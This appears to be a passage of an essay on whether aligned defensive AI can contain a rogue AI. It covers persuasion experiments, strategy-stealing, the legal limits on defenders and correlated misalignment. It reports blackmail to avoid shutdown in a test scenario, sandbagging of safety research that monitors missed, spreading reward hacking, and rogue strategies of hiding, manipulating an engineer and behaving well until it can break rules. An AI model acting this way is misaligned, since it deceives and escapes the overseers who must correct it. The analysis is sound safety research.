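AI can shift opinions in conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and telling them which strategy to use increased it by up to 27 percent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

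The same ability can help defenders. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), an AI talked with 2,190 people and argued against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99 percent of a sample of the AI's claims as true.

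Simply showing people an AI's verdict works less well. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna et al., 2024) found that ChatGPT identified 90 percent of false headlines, but its verdicts didn't make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When it wrongly called a true headline false, people believed that headline less. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but readers still have to decide which AI to trust.

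All these experiments paid people to take part, whereas a propagandist first has to get their attention. How many people a message reaches can easily matter more than how persuasive it is. If an AI changed the minds of 5 percent of the 1,000 people who talked to it, it would persuade 50 people. An article that persuaded only one reader in a thousand would persuade 1,000 people if a million read it.

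### The Russian and Iranian campaigns

*Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes two campaigns that fit this pattern. Russian operators ran a fake research organization in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, but that local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for produced much of the published research. Some of the operation's claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

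The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian campaign invented seven Western journalists and published nearly 100 articles under their names. Its AI-written comments on social media appeared to get little attention. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that in both the Iranian and Russian campaigns, stories placed in established media seem to have reached more people than fake social media accounts did. OpenAI found that an earlier Russian campaign, with an elaborate website of copied academic work, also appears to have reached relatively few people.

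AI had made writing easier, but the operators still depended on editors to reach an audience. Software that detects AI-written text would have missed much of the Russian material, since people wrote it. OpenAI could investigate because the operators used its service, even to write reports to their superiors. But it knows only about the campaigns it caught, and the ones it missed may have worked better.

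A rogue AI might need to persuade only one person, such as an engineer with access to a data center or an official who asks it for advice every day and slowly comes to trust it. Experiments on political opinions don't measure how often AI could persuade someone to break a rule at work. Ordinary safeguards can help, such as requiring two people to approve an important action, but they work less well if both people rely on the same AI.

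### The four domains compared

| Domain | Who has the advantage now | Who may have it later | How sure the evidence allows one to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Attackers against owners who patch slowly; defenders who can repair their own code within days | Defenders, if owners install fixes quickly and replace old devices | Fairly sure about the present, less sure about how long the change will take |
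| Biology | Attackers once a contagious pathogen is loose, though few people can produce one | Attackers if AI and robots replace laboratory skill first; defenders if screening, detection and clean air become widespread first | Fairly sure that outbreaks outrun vaccines; unsure how much 2026 models help in a laboratory |
| War | Defenders of a well-watched front and states with hidden nuclear weapons; attackers who use cheap drones against unprotected targets | Unclear, because AI improves both finding and hiding, and both drones and interceptors | Not very sure, since most of the evidence comes from one war and from theory |
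| Persuasion | Neither side clearly | Attackers if many people rely on an AI that serves somebody else; defenders if people have accurate AI that they trust | Fairly sure that AI can shift opinions in experiments; unsure about elections or the persuasion of one important person |

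## Can AI systems that obey limits match one that does not?

Defensive AI systems that obey laws and human orders can probably match a rogue AI system if they start with far more resources, find it early and have permission to act. But if the rogue's resources grew twice as fast as theirs, they would lose even a huge head start in about a year. Obeying limits slows defenders and rules out some tactics, but it also lets them use computers, money, factories and courts openly, which a rogue in hiding can't do.

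### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives the best-known argument that defenders can keep up. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. The humans could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and every group could copy the AI's strategy. If the strategy works equally well for everyone, all 100 competitors should end up with the same influence on average, so humans would keep 99 percent of the total.

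The argument works only if, for any strategy that helps an unaligned AI shape the long-run future, a similar-sized group of humans has a strategy that gives them about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it, as they can with money, land or computing power. Humans need that flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants only paperclips doesn't need it and can turn its 1 percent of resources into paperclips right away. Humans have no reason to copy this, and *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that the loss then stops at 1 percent. The dangerous strategies are those that gain the AI more power, and many of these would be useful to humans too.

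The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Christiano expects humans' own AI to be as good as a rogue AI at finding strategies, so humans wouldn't need to watch the rogue and copy its moves. If buying a chip factory is a good investment, an aligned AI should also discover this, and the profits would go to the AI's owners.

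### Taylor's theorem

Christiano took the idea of splitting into equal groups from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share of a prize, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric if the shares depend on what the players do and not on who they are. Taylor proved that if a coalition in a symmetric game knows the other side's policy and has at least (m − 1)/m of the players, where m is a whole number above 1, it can expect at least (m − 1)/m of the prize.

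With m = 100, the coalition has 99 percent of the players and forms 99 teams, each the same size as the opposing group. Every team chooses its actions the way the opponents choose theirs. Because the game is symmetric, all 100 groups, including the opponents, expect the same share, which is at most a hundredth. The teams don't need to coordinate with one another, which is useful because, as Taylor notes, a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

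Small groups have no such guarantee. In another of Taylor's games, each player picks an option from a long list, and those who picked the most popular option split the prize. A coalition with most of the players can choose an option at random and have all its members pick it. With 1,000 options, an outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing right, so the coalition gets almost all of the prize.

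Taylor considers the theorem good news if a large majority of powerful AI systems are aligned, but she doubts that one group can easily copy another's strategy in the real world. The best way to gain resources depends on where an agent starts. A rogue AI that already runs inside a bank's network can do things that no outside system can copy. The theorem also assumes the prize has a fixed size, but a war can destroy much of what the two sides are fighting over.

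Christiano adds that humans with 99 percent of the resources could do better than copy the AI, because a majority can stop a minority. Police, for example, arrest a gang of thieves rather than try to earn more than the gang does. But the majority can do this only if it finds the AI, agrees on what to do and has the authority to do it.

### How the assumption can fail

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Nine of them fall into four groups.

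| Problem | Christiano's failure modes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Some goals are easier to pursue than others | Nobody can build aligned AI; institutions pursue their own aims; some ideas persuade people more easily; some groups unite more easily | Developers can train an AI to raise sales but not to serve its customers' real interests |
| Humans need protection | Bodies are fragile; people's wishes can change under manipulation | A rogue AI releases a plague that can't harm it |
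| The contest can destroy the prize | Threats; recklessness | A small group threatens to wreck the world unless it gets half |
| Humans want other things too | Spending on goals besides long-run influence | People spend most of their income on food, housing and pleasure |

The other two are changes in human values over generations and some strange possibilities involving simulated worlds. Neither has much to do with defense against a rogue AI in the next few decades.

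Christiano thinks the lack of an aligned AI is the most important failure. If every highly capable AI wanted paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for somebody who also wanted paperclips. Without a trustworthy AI, humans could not use their computers to help the defense. If they ran a misaligned AI by mistake, they would strengthen the attack.

A rogue AI could threaten people in ways they can't threaten it, because it doesn't get sick or eat. It could release a pathogen or ruin the ecosystems that people need for food. But AI systems need electricity, cooling and spare parts, so Christiano accepts that humans might have the advantage instead. They could cut the power to a data center if they didn't need it themselves.

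Persuasion is harder to guard against. If an aligned AI does whatever its owner wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing the owner's mind. The owner could stop talking to strangers, but most people would find that much worse than staying away from a physical danger. Some ideas may also spread more easily than others. If people were easier to win over to a simple ideology than to a subtle set of values, the ideology's supporters could gain power through persuasion in a way nobody else could copy.

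A threat can let a small group win far more than its share. In Christiano's example, 1 percent of the world's agents threaten to destroy everything unless they get half. The other 99 percent can't answer with the same threat, because carrying it out would destroy what they want to keep. Christiano has no firm view of how serious this problem is.

Recklessness can have a similar effect even if both sides have equal power. A contributor to the forum LessWrong illustrated this with a game, retold here as a race between two AI developers, one careful and one reckless. The careful developer values its own victory at 3, its rival's victory at 2 and a disaster in which both lose at 0. The reckless developer values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. The careful developer moves first and can wait, give up, or take a shortcut with a 60 percent chance of winning the race and a 40 percent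 chance of causing the disaster. If it waits, its rival has the same choice, and if both wait, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

The reckless developer would take the shortcut, which is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to it, because waiting is worth only 1.5. The careful developer can predict this, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to it, compared with 1.8 for the shortcut and 2 for giving up. It therefore gives up, and the reckless developer wins without taking any risk.

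The game fits a race between companies better than a fight with a hostile AI. If the rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, giving up is worth 0 to the careful developer, and its best move is to take the shortcut, accepting a 40 percent chance of disaster to stay in the race. Christiano is less worried about recklessness, because he thinks somebody who wants to kill everyone is much more likely to cause extinction than somebody who is careless.

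After listing these problems, Christiano still treats the assumption as a plausible default. Zvi Mowshowitz praised the post in a later review, but its list of exceptions had persuaded him of the opposite. Both can be right, depending on the kind of competition. An aligned AI could probably do nearly everything a rogue could in investment and research. But attackers and defenders are in such different positions in blackmail and biological attack that copying the rogue is useless, and defenders have to rely on protection and on stopping the rogue first.

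### How a large lead can shrink

People don't devote everything they own to shaping the distant future. Suppose the rogue AI spends all of its 1 percent on gaining long-run influence, while humans spend a tenth of their 99 percent. The rogue's share of that influence is then 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9 percent. Humans would still have most of the influence, but they would outspend the rogue by only about 10 to 1, rather than 99 to 1. In the simple model, 10 to 1 is too little to contain a rogue when stopping each unit of attack takes 20 units of defense, though 99 to 1 would be enough.

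People can spend more in an emergency. The United States raised its military spending from less than 2 percent of its economy in 1940 to more than a third in 1944. It could do that because the danger was obvious and the war lasted years. A rogue AI that avoided notice would give people no reason to make such a sacrifice.

Differences in growth rate matter even more. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares an investment fund that triples its money every year with one that doubles it. If they start with equal amounts, the faster fund has about 98 percent of their combined money after ten years.

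Suppose defenders start with 99 times the rogue's resources, and the rogue doubles its resources every month while the defenders double theirs every two months. The defenders' lead then halves every two months. It takes about 6.6 halvings to erase a 99-fold lead, so the rogue catches up in about 13 months.

| Time the defenders take to double | Time until the rogue catches up |
|---|---|
| 1.1 months | 73 months |
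| 1.5 months | 20 months |
| 2 months | 13 months |
| 4 months | 9 months |
| They don't grow | 7 months |

Defenders can therefore tolerate a small handicap. Those who are 10 percent slower have about six years to find the rogue, while those who take twice as long have at most a year, and in practice less. If canceling one unit of attack takes 20 units of defense, they can no longer contain the rogue after about four and a half months.

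In the 13-month case, the rogue's resources would grow almost ten-thousandfold. Nobody can build chips or power stations at that rate, so the growth would have to come from stealing computers or discovering much better algorithms. Theft would shorten the time further, because every stolen computer is also a loss to the defenders. The defenders might get a new algorithm through a leak or their own research, and then they would grow faster too.

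### What defenders may not do

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?* (2022) that out-of-control AI systems would have advantages that good ones lack. The out-of-control systems could steal, spread lies to manipulate people and institutions, and start wars, pandemics and blackouts. Even if the good systems were just as intelligent, their owners would not let them do most of these things. The out-of-control systems also wouldn't have to get many people with different beliefs and goals to agree on a plan.

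The limits that matter to defenders are those on entering other people's computers and shutting down other people's AI, since defenders have no need to start a pandemic. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into somebody else's computer, even to stop an attack that comes from it. A hospital's AI could block a rogue AI from the hospital's own network, but it couldn't legally delete the rogue from the rented server where it was running.

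What a defensive AI may do therefore depends on who operates it. Otto and SammyDMartin, who also proposed the single-domain claim, describe five legal forms a defensive AI could take.

| Legal form | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' systems | Has few legal options outside its clients' own servers |
| Police | Investigate and stop crimes | Must wait for someone to break the law and can act only in its own country |
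| Army | Act in other countries | Usually can't act against its own citizens, and the target country may see an attack as an act of war |
| Security service | Act in secret, at home or abroad | Can cause an international crisis if another country discovers the operation |
| Sovereign | Do whatever the constitution allows a government to do | Might need a democratic mandate, which voters may refuse |

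A sovereign AI is one that has taken over the work of a state or closely advises its leader. It would have the most freedom to fight a rogue AI, but it would also hold the kind of power that people want to keep from a rogue AI. Otto and SammyDMartin think a defensive AI in any of the other four forms would have to reliably follow the intentions of a country's political leaders.

Jurisdiction slows even ordinary police work. German police began investigating Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers, in 2018. Police from eight countries took control of it in January 2021, but it was back by November. A rogue AI with copies in eight countries would create the same legal problem, and it might move to a ninth while officials processed legal requests.

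A private defender also needs the owner's consent to interfere with an AI. A company that loses control of its AI will probably welcome help, but another owner might not believe that the AI is dangerous, or might want it to take over because they expect it to run the world better than people do. The police could act without consent, but only if the AI had broken a law, and Otto and SammyDMartin warn that an AI might gain power by manipulating people without breaking any.

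Courts can sometimes remove the need for consent. In April 2021 a US court let the FBI delete hackers' tools from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers without telling the owners first. The operation came about six weeks after Microsoft published patches for the flaws the hackers used. Governments could prepare for a rogue AI by giving judges a faster procedure and agreeing in advance when one country may act on servers in another. But broader powers would be easier to abuse. For example, a government could label a critic's AI a rogue to get permission to delete it.

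Public trust can limit what defenders do even when the law allows it. If a defensive AI shut down a hospital's computers by mistake, voters might demand that the government switch it off. Otto and SammyDMartin expect an AI that operates outside the law to face more backlash as it becomes more powerful. A rogue AI has no such reputation to protect, unless it depends on people who still trust it.

### The cost of approval and testing

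Human approval can slow defenders down a great deal, even if few of their actions need it. Suppose an AI can complete ten actions in ten minutes, but a person must approve one of them, which takes half an hour. The ten actions now take 40 minutes, so the AI works at a quarter of its normal speed. This delay hardly matters against a hacker who needs a week, but it could be decisive against an AI that can finish an attack in 20 minutes.

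Defenders can save time by approving rules in advance. Banks already let software block a suspicious card payment without asking an employee, because a mistaken block is easy to reverse. Similarly, a defensive AI could isolate an infected computer without asking, but wait for a person's approval before cutting off a city's internet. Safeguards can also block the wrong people, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July 2026 break-in.

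Safety testing delays the use of each new model. If effective capability grows tenfold a year, a developer who tests every model for two months uses systems about two-thirds as capable as the untested ones. If it grew tenfold a month, the tested systems would be a hundredth as capable. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for what developers give up to make AI safe, including the time spent on testing and any ability a system loses when it is made more cautious.

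A rogue AI might also face part of this tax. If it builds a more capable successor, it has to make sure the successor shares its goals, which is the same problem human developers face. It could avoid the problem by making exact copies of itself, but its intelligence would then stay the same while the defenders' models improved. It might also be reckless enough to skip the tests.

### Wei Dai's objection

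Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, sees a deeper problem with Christiano's plan than delay. Christiano wants AI that is corrigible, which means roughly that it helps people stay in control and correct it. In the comments on Christiano's post, Dai objected that such an AI will defer to its user even when the user is mistaken, for example about which resources will matter later. An unaligned AI with superhuman skill at long-term planning can exploit those mistakes. Dai doubted that an AI guided by human judgment could match a rogue AI whose strategy people can't understand.

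Christiano replied that he had broader instructions in mind than Dai supposed. A user would tell the AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" rather than to start a car company, and the AI would work out how. An even smarter AI would train it, so its judgment of which resources are useful would draw on everything a rogue AI might know. If the user believed that rivals were gathering more useful resources, the AI would serve the user better by gathering the same ones.

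Dai answered with an example from chess. A person playing against a superhuman AI may know that the opponent is getting better positions, but can't use that knowledge without handing every move to an AI that plays only to win. In later replies, Christiano explained that "a user's preferences" meant what the user would want after careful reflection. This cleared up some of the confusion but didn't settle whether an AI serving those preferences could keep up with a rogue AI.

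Christiano's reply works best for goals people can check afterwards. An owner can't follow every trade an investment AI makes, but can see whether the money is there and withdraw it. Defense is harder to check, because a year without attacks could mean that the defenses are working or that the rogue AI is still preparing. Dai's objection is also strongest when the contest is fast, because people then have to give their AI broad authority before they know whether they can trust it, and if it is misaligned, they may create the danger they wanted to prevent.

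### What a rogue gives up by hiding

Defenders who act lawfully can do many things that a fugitive AI can't. They can buy a hundred thousand chips, connect them to a power station and train a new model for months. They can sign contracts and sue suppliers who break them. They can also raise money from investors, hire experts, ask rivals for help and publish warnings to network administrators worldwide. One reply to Byrnes is that people would make it very hard for an AI to operate if they hadn't verified it as safe, or had caught it lying or stealing.

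A rogue in hiding would have to do without most of this. It could rent computers under a false name, but a very large order would attract attention. If a human accomplice cheated it, it couldn't go to court. Its copies would need to exchange messages, and each message could give them away. Osama bin Laden's last hideout had no telephone or internet connection, so he relied on couriers, which slowed his orders. American intelligence found him by following one of them.

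Fast growth also makes hiding harder. Suppose a rogue doubles its hidden sites every month, starting with one, and each site has a 1 percent chance per month of discovery. By the end of the seventh month, it has accumulated 127 site-months, and the chance that nobody has found a site is 0.99^127, or about 28 percent. After ten months, the chance is about 0.003 percent. Someone would almost certainly find a site belonging to the rogue that needed 13 months to catch up with the defenders before it caught up.

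This estimate assumes that the rogue gets no better at hiding and that discoveries are independent. Finding one site helps only if defenders can trace the others or recognize the same software elsewhere. The rogue might grow slowly, which would leave it weak for longer but give defenders less to notice. Or it might need secrecy only until it was strong enough to fight in the open.

A misaligned AI can avoid the difficulties of hiding by never running away. If it behaves well enough to stay in use, its owner will pay for its chips, give it access to customers and defend it in court. It would then have the advantages of a lawful system while it waited for a chance to break the rules. People could also inspect it, retrain it or switch it off, but they would have to suspect it first.

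## Would AI systems become misaligned together?

AI systems from different developers already make many of the same mistakes, so a weakness in one defender may well appear in others. There is much less evidence that they would share harmful goals. In some tests, models from several companies misbehaved in the same way, but in other tests, two models from one company behaved quite differently.

The argument that many AI systems would keep each other in check depends on some systems staying aligned when others become misaligned. That might not happen if misalignment is correlated, meaning that shared causes produce it in many systems at once. The contest LeCun expected between "my good AI" and "your bad AI" would then be rare, because there would usually be either very few misaligned systems or very few aligned ones to defend against them.

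### Hubinger's argument

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that developers will build advanced AI systems so similarly that aligned and misaligned ones will rarely exist at the same time. His reasons are mostly about cost. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies and adapt them to different jobs instead of training a new model for each. Most other organizations will pay to use an existing model. A rival that insists on training its own, such as a foreign military, will copy the method that has already worked, because a failed attempt would waste so much money.

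Hubinger also expected developers to use each generation of AI to build the next, so each generation could pass on its alignment, good or bad. Small and reckless developers would eventually be able to build such systems too, but he thought the best models would be far ahead by then.

Much of this fits the AI industry of 2026, where thousands of products run on perhaps a dozen base models. His point about reckless developers fits less well, because a reckless developer can modify an open-weight model that is only months behind the best models.

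If Hubinger is right, the alignment of the first advanced system matters a great deal, since later ones will probably resemble it. People might also get less warning. To avoid being replaced by its developer, a lone misaligned AI might act too early and get caught. But if its replacement would have the same aims, the AI has less reason to hurry, and all the misaligned systems could wait for a better moment.

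Several people disagreed in the comments on Hubinger's post.

- **Different fine-tuning.** One commenter expected developers to use similar algorithms but then fine-tune their models (train them further for particular jobs) on very different data, which could change their alignment. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough, fine-tuning mostly points it at a task without changing what it is trying to do.
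- **Different trained models.** Another commenter expected similar learning algorithms to produce different trained models, and asked why nobody would fine-tune an aligned system into a misaligned one.
- **Different users.** Identical systems can still have conflicting interests if they serve different people. Humans are also very similar to one another, and they often fail to cooperate.
- **Different kinds of AI.** Developers might learn to align chatbots but not the systems they train to make money, so both aligned and misaligned systems would exist.

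A supporter of Hubinger compared AI to fighter planes, which had similar designs whichever country built them. Nearly all First World War fighters were biplanes, and most Second World War fighters were metal monoplanes. But a successful project can also produce two designs. The Manhattan Project developed two quite different atomic bombs because its leaders weren't sure which would work, and both did.

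Later experiments support the commenters' point about fine-tuning. In 2025 Jan Betley and other researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. A small amount of further training can therefore make one copy misaligned while the others stay unchanged, although a company that made this mistake in a popular product would spread it to every user.

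### What AI systems share

| Shared cause | How it could misalign many systems | Would a second developer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Developers train on much of the same public text, including stories in which AI turns on people | Not much |
| Architecture | The transformer design may favor similar shortcuts in every model that uses it | Not much |
| Training methods | If people reward answers that only look good, models may learn to deceive them | Yes, if it uses other methods |
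| Copying of successful designs | A hidden flaw spreads along with a popular design | Yes, if it doesn't copy |
| Training on other models' outputs | A model may pick up its teacher's faults | Yes, if it avoids such data |

Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that a second AI vendor brings different training methods but usually much of the same data. Buying AI from two companies is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems.

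A model can pick up traits from another model's outputs even when nobody can see those traits in the data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and other researchers made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. The same method passed on misalignment, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. But the effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models. That suggests hidden traits don't spread this way between systems built on different base models, though a model can still learn bad behavior that appears openly in its training data.

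### Ten defenders and one shared cause

Suppose ten defensive AI systems each have a 10 percent chance of being misaligned. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misaligned is 0.1^10, or 1 in 10 billion.

Now suppose half of each system's risk comes from a single cause that affects all ten, such as a flaw in a shared training method. That cause has a 5 percent chance of occurring, and when it does, every system becomes misaligned. Each system still has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, but the chance that all ten are misaligned together is now about 5 percent.

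| Number of defenders | All misaligned if the risks are independent | All misaligned if half the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.0% |
| 100 | Practically never | 5.0% |

Adding a second defender helps a great deal, but adding more after the third makes almost no difference. Even a small shared risk outweighs the independent risks. If only 1 percent of each system's risk were shared, all ten would fail together once in 1,000 times, ten million times as often as if their risks were independent.

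As with the 10,000 copies of one model, similarity also makes it less likely that at least one of the ten systems is misaligned. The chance falls from 65 percent to about 45 percent if half the risk is shared. Similar systems are therefore safer when a single misaligned system could cause a disaster, such as by releasing a pathogen, while different systems are safer against a slow takeover attempt, which the remaining aligned systems could resist.

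Systems can also fail together because some situations are hard for all of them, even if no single cause disables them all. Suppose one AI writes software and another checks it, and each fails on 5 percent of programs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.25 percent of programs. But if all the failures fall among the hardest tenth of programs, and each AI fails on a random half of those, both fail on 2.5 percent of all programs (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5), ten times as many.

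Ghanem proposes measuring this ratio by comparing how often a checker misses the writer's flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. In the example, it misses 50 percent of the writer's flaws and 5 percent of the others, so the ratio is 10. A ratio of 1 would mean the two fail independently.

### Evidence of shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the mistakes of more than 350 models. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On HELM, a public leaderboard, they did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

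Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. After subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, they still found that models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching to another architecture, Mamba, might not be enough to make models more different.

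The researchers also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after taking accuracy into account. For example, a large model from the Qwen family judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model did better, getting 51 percent right compared with the small Qwen model's 41 percent. A defensive AI that checks another AI's plans might similarly approve a bad one because it would have made the same mistake.

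Models also make similar errors in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means their errors rose and fell exactly together. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

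These correlations probably exaggerate how alike the models are, because some events surprise everybody. If three careful forecasters each give an event a 10 percent chance and it happens, all three are wrong by 90 percentage points, even if none influenced the others. In addition, the human range comes from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions. But the models shared a bias that surprising events don't easily explain, since all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

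### The dispute over question difficulty

The same problem affects the studies of multiple-choice questions. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) used item response theory, the method behind Epoch AI's index, to reanalyze both leaderboards while allowing some questions and answer choices to be harder than others. Most of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some pairs of models went from strongly similar to slightly less similar than expected by chance. Garg also worked on the paper by Kim and colleagues, so the reanalysis is partly a criticism of his own earlier method.

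The simplest interpretation is that models agree because they all find the same questions hard, but the only evidence that a question is hard is that many models get it wrong. If every model had learned the same false fact from the internet, the method would count the question as difficult, and the shared flaw would not appear in the results.

Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models. When they analyzed those models alone, they found almost no excess similarity, even though the models probably share much of their design and data. The similarity appeared as they added other companies' models, because these could answer some questions that OpenAI's couldn't.

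The researchers therefore can't say which interpretation is right for HELM, where the models may all be too similar for the method to work. They are more confident about the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a wider variety of models. Those models formed two groups, which matched the models' developers more closely than the kinds of questions the models were good at, and the researchers concluded that some real similarity exists.

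Goel and colleagues had dismissed question difficulty as a major explanation because models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Jo and colleagues' analysis makes that conclusion less certain, because their result changed greatly when they estimated each question's difficulty separately.

Both explanations are bad for defenders, because either way several systems fail on the same problem. But the remedy depends on the cause. If models fail because they learned from the same data, a model trained on different data might catch what the others miss. If the problem is simply hard, another model of the same ability won't help much, and defenders need a more capable one.

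### Shared mistakes and shared goals

Two AI systems can make the same mistake and still have different goals. If every bank's fraud detector overlooks the same trick, a thief can rob all the banks, even though none of the detectors has the thief's goals. The detectors would be misaligned together only if they pursued aims their owners didn't intend.

Even if many misaligned systems existed at the same time, they might not cooperate, because their aims might conflict. Hubinger expected misaligned systems to have similar aims because similar training would favor the same simple substitutes for what people wanted. If developers reward AI for raising profits, for example, many systems might pursue profits and little else. But each might pursue only its own company's profits, which would make them competitors.

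Researchers can't observe a model's goals directly, but they can compare how models from different developers act in the same situation. In June 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models control of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both tried blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

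This is probably the strongest evidence that models from different companies can misbehave in the same way. Five companies trained these models separately, and none intended them to blackmail anyone. But Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model had few other ways to avoid replacement, and the models may have recognized a familiar plot. Those numbers don't measure how often deployed systems would behave this way.

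Stated preferences also seem to converge. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and other researchers repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, and found that more capable models had more similar preferences. This fits the idea that shared training data produces shared values, but a model's survey answers may differ from what it does when it has real tools and a task to finish.

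Other tests have found large differences between models. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16 percent when described as research to make AI more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no such gap. In UK AISI's July 2026 incident, Claude Mythos 5 took nearly all the actions against real targets, though that share also depends on how many runs each model had.

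OpenAI's result is evidence against the strongest form of Hubinger's claim, because the newer model had a fault that an earlier OpenAI model lacked. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, but could not identify the exact cause. A developer could therefore introduce a fault without copying it from anyone.

The result also shows how copying can spread a fault, since every copy of Astra comes from the same training. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior. If a company had used Astra for all its safety research, every project might have slowed at once. Giving some of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol would have given the company a chance to notice the difference between the models.

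### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI systems can also become less trustworthy together after deployment by copying one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The rules forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

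Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's work. Among agents who saw in the record that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 percent of the agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. But even a rejected cheat shows them a method that passes the test, so removing it from the record might work better than labeling it.

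Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. In the first round after its cheat appeared, 11 percent of the agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 percent did. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for agents without one. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12 percent of agents cheated after three rounds.

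The habit of cheating didn't always last. Among agents that continued to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated if they had seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32 percent if they had not. But the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

Training defenders independently is therefore not enough to keep their failures independent. Ten systems could start with unrelated flaws and still fail together if they read the same records. However, these experiments showed the spread of a way to pass a programming test, which is very different from a wish to seize power.

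The spread also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing one. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's models are generally more honest, because Vaid tested only one of them and cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A network that mixed different models might slow the spread, but Vaid's large networks all used a single OpenAI model.

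### What deliberate diversity can do

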